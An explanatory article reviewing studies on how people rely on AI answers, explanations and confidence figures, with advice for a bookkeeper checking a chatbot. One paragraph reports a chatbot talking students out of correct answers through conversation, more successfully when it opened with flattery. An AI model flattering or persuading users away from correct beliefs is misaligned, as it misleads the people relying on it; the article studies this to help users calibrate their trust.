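Most chatbot answers include reasons but don't state confidence as a percentage. A good explanation lets a user find a mistake, though fluent wording can make the mistake harder to notice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations against confidence percentages on two kinds of problem. In both experiments the AI was right on six questions out of ten, and each condition had 20 participants. "Errors corrected" is the share of the AI's wrong answers for which people found the right one.

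| | Visual puzzles: accuracy | Visual puzzles: errors corrected | Verbal logic: accuracy | Verbal logic: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer with an explanation | 57.0% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| AI's answer with a probability for each option | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as people who saw explanations, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly either. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialized puzzle-solving network, so the two groups saw different mistakes.

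On the verbal logic questions, which came from the LSAT, one model supplied the answers, probabilities and explanations. Explanations clearly helped most, and only they raised people's scores above the 60% they would have got by copying the AI. Probabilities did no better than the answer alone, at 48.5%. A plausible reason for the contrast with the visual questions is that a reader can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. The bookkeeper's questions are closer to the LSAT in this respect, provided the explanation cites a rule the bookkeeper can look up.

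Explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer but rose after the explanation. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

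### How an available answer displaces "I don't know"

People can also become overconfident without seeing a percentage or a long explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it almost always got wrong.

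In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. People working alone averaged 30 and were right on 28% of the questions, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With the AI available, average confidence was 76 and accuracy was 10%.

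Paying people for right answers helped a little. In some versions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people with the AI were right on 16% of the questions and declined 8%, which works out to an average loss of 6 cents a question. People without it were right on 27% and declined 41%, losing about half a cent. The payments made people with the AI consult it less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people working alone.

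The AI was nearly always wrong by design, so the losses don't measure the usual effect of consulting an AI. If it had been right on most of the questions, the same behavior would have worked well. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, apart from one about a character's vehicle. They also didn't vary the AI's stated confidence, so a clear "20%" might have restored some of the "I don't know" answers that people stopped giving. The experiments do show that an answer can make people more confident even when they have no evidence that its source is reliable.

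### What each policy asks of the user

Ignoring stated confidence is simple and has the best worst case, as argued earlier, but people who do so can still be swayed by the rest of what a chatbot says. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot didn't need to state a percentage to persuade students. Among students who were sure of the right answer, it changed the minds of 42% through conversation, compared with 17% for a message that only named the answer. The odds of success were about two and a half times as high when the chatbot opened with flattery, though the researchers did not assign flattery at random. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade.

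A strict discounter also has to rely on every answer equally, which doesn't come naturally to people. Cohen and colleagues told the participants in their staged experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. People who could solve only 37% of the puzzles themselves should have copied nearly every answer, but they ended up at about 50%. Fregosi and colleagues' participants had the opposite difficulty, since they couldn't disregard a label in front of them. A discounter can easily avoid that problem by not asking for percentages, since chatbots mostly give them only when asked.

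Weighting confidence by its track record takes more work than ignoring it, but less self-control. The participants who never learned to read reversed confidence could have kept a tally of right and wrong answers at high and low confidence, which would have shown the pattern within a dozen or so rounds. With a written record, people don't have to judge a chatbot's reliability by feel, and the record keeps them from giving too much weight to a run of five confident errors.

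Users still have to act on the corrected figure, and they may do that better by following a fixed rule than by judging each case. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to their visual puzzles would have been if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% the same participants achieved by weighing the probabilities themselves. The researchers applied this rule to results they already had, so it needs a test on new participants. The bookkeeper could similarly set the threshold for checking in advance and not reconsider it whenever an answer sounds convincing.

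The record is only as good as the feedback that goes into it. A bookkeeper who checks an answer by asking the chatbot to explain it is in much the same position as the students who got no feedback, and may record a persuasive wrong answer as correct. Writing down one's own answer first is not enough, because those students did that and switched anyway. The outcome has to come from a source other than the chatbot, such as the official guidance or the tax authority's decision.

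The same applies to people who follow the simpler rule of checking only a chatbot's low-confidence answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had got wrong. On the questions the AI had right, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy well above what they managed alone. On those it had wrong, the suggestions brought no meaningful gain, and people adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not. The AI's low confidence had correctly identified questions that needed a human, but its suggestions then undid much of the benefit. So a bookkeeper who sees "40%" should open the guidance before rereading the chatbot's answer.
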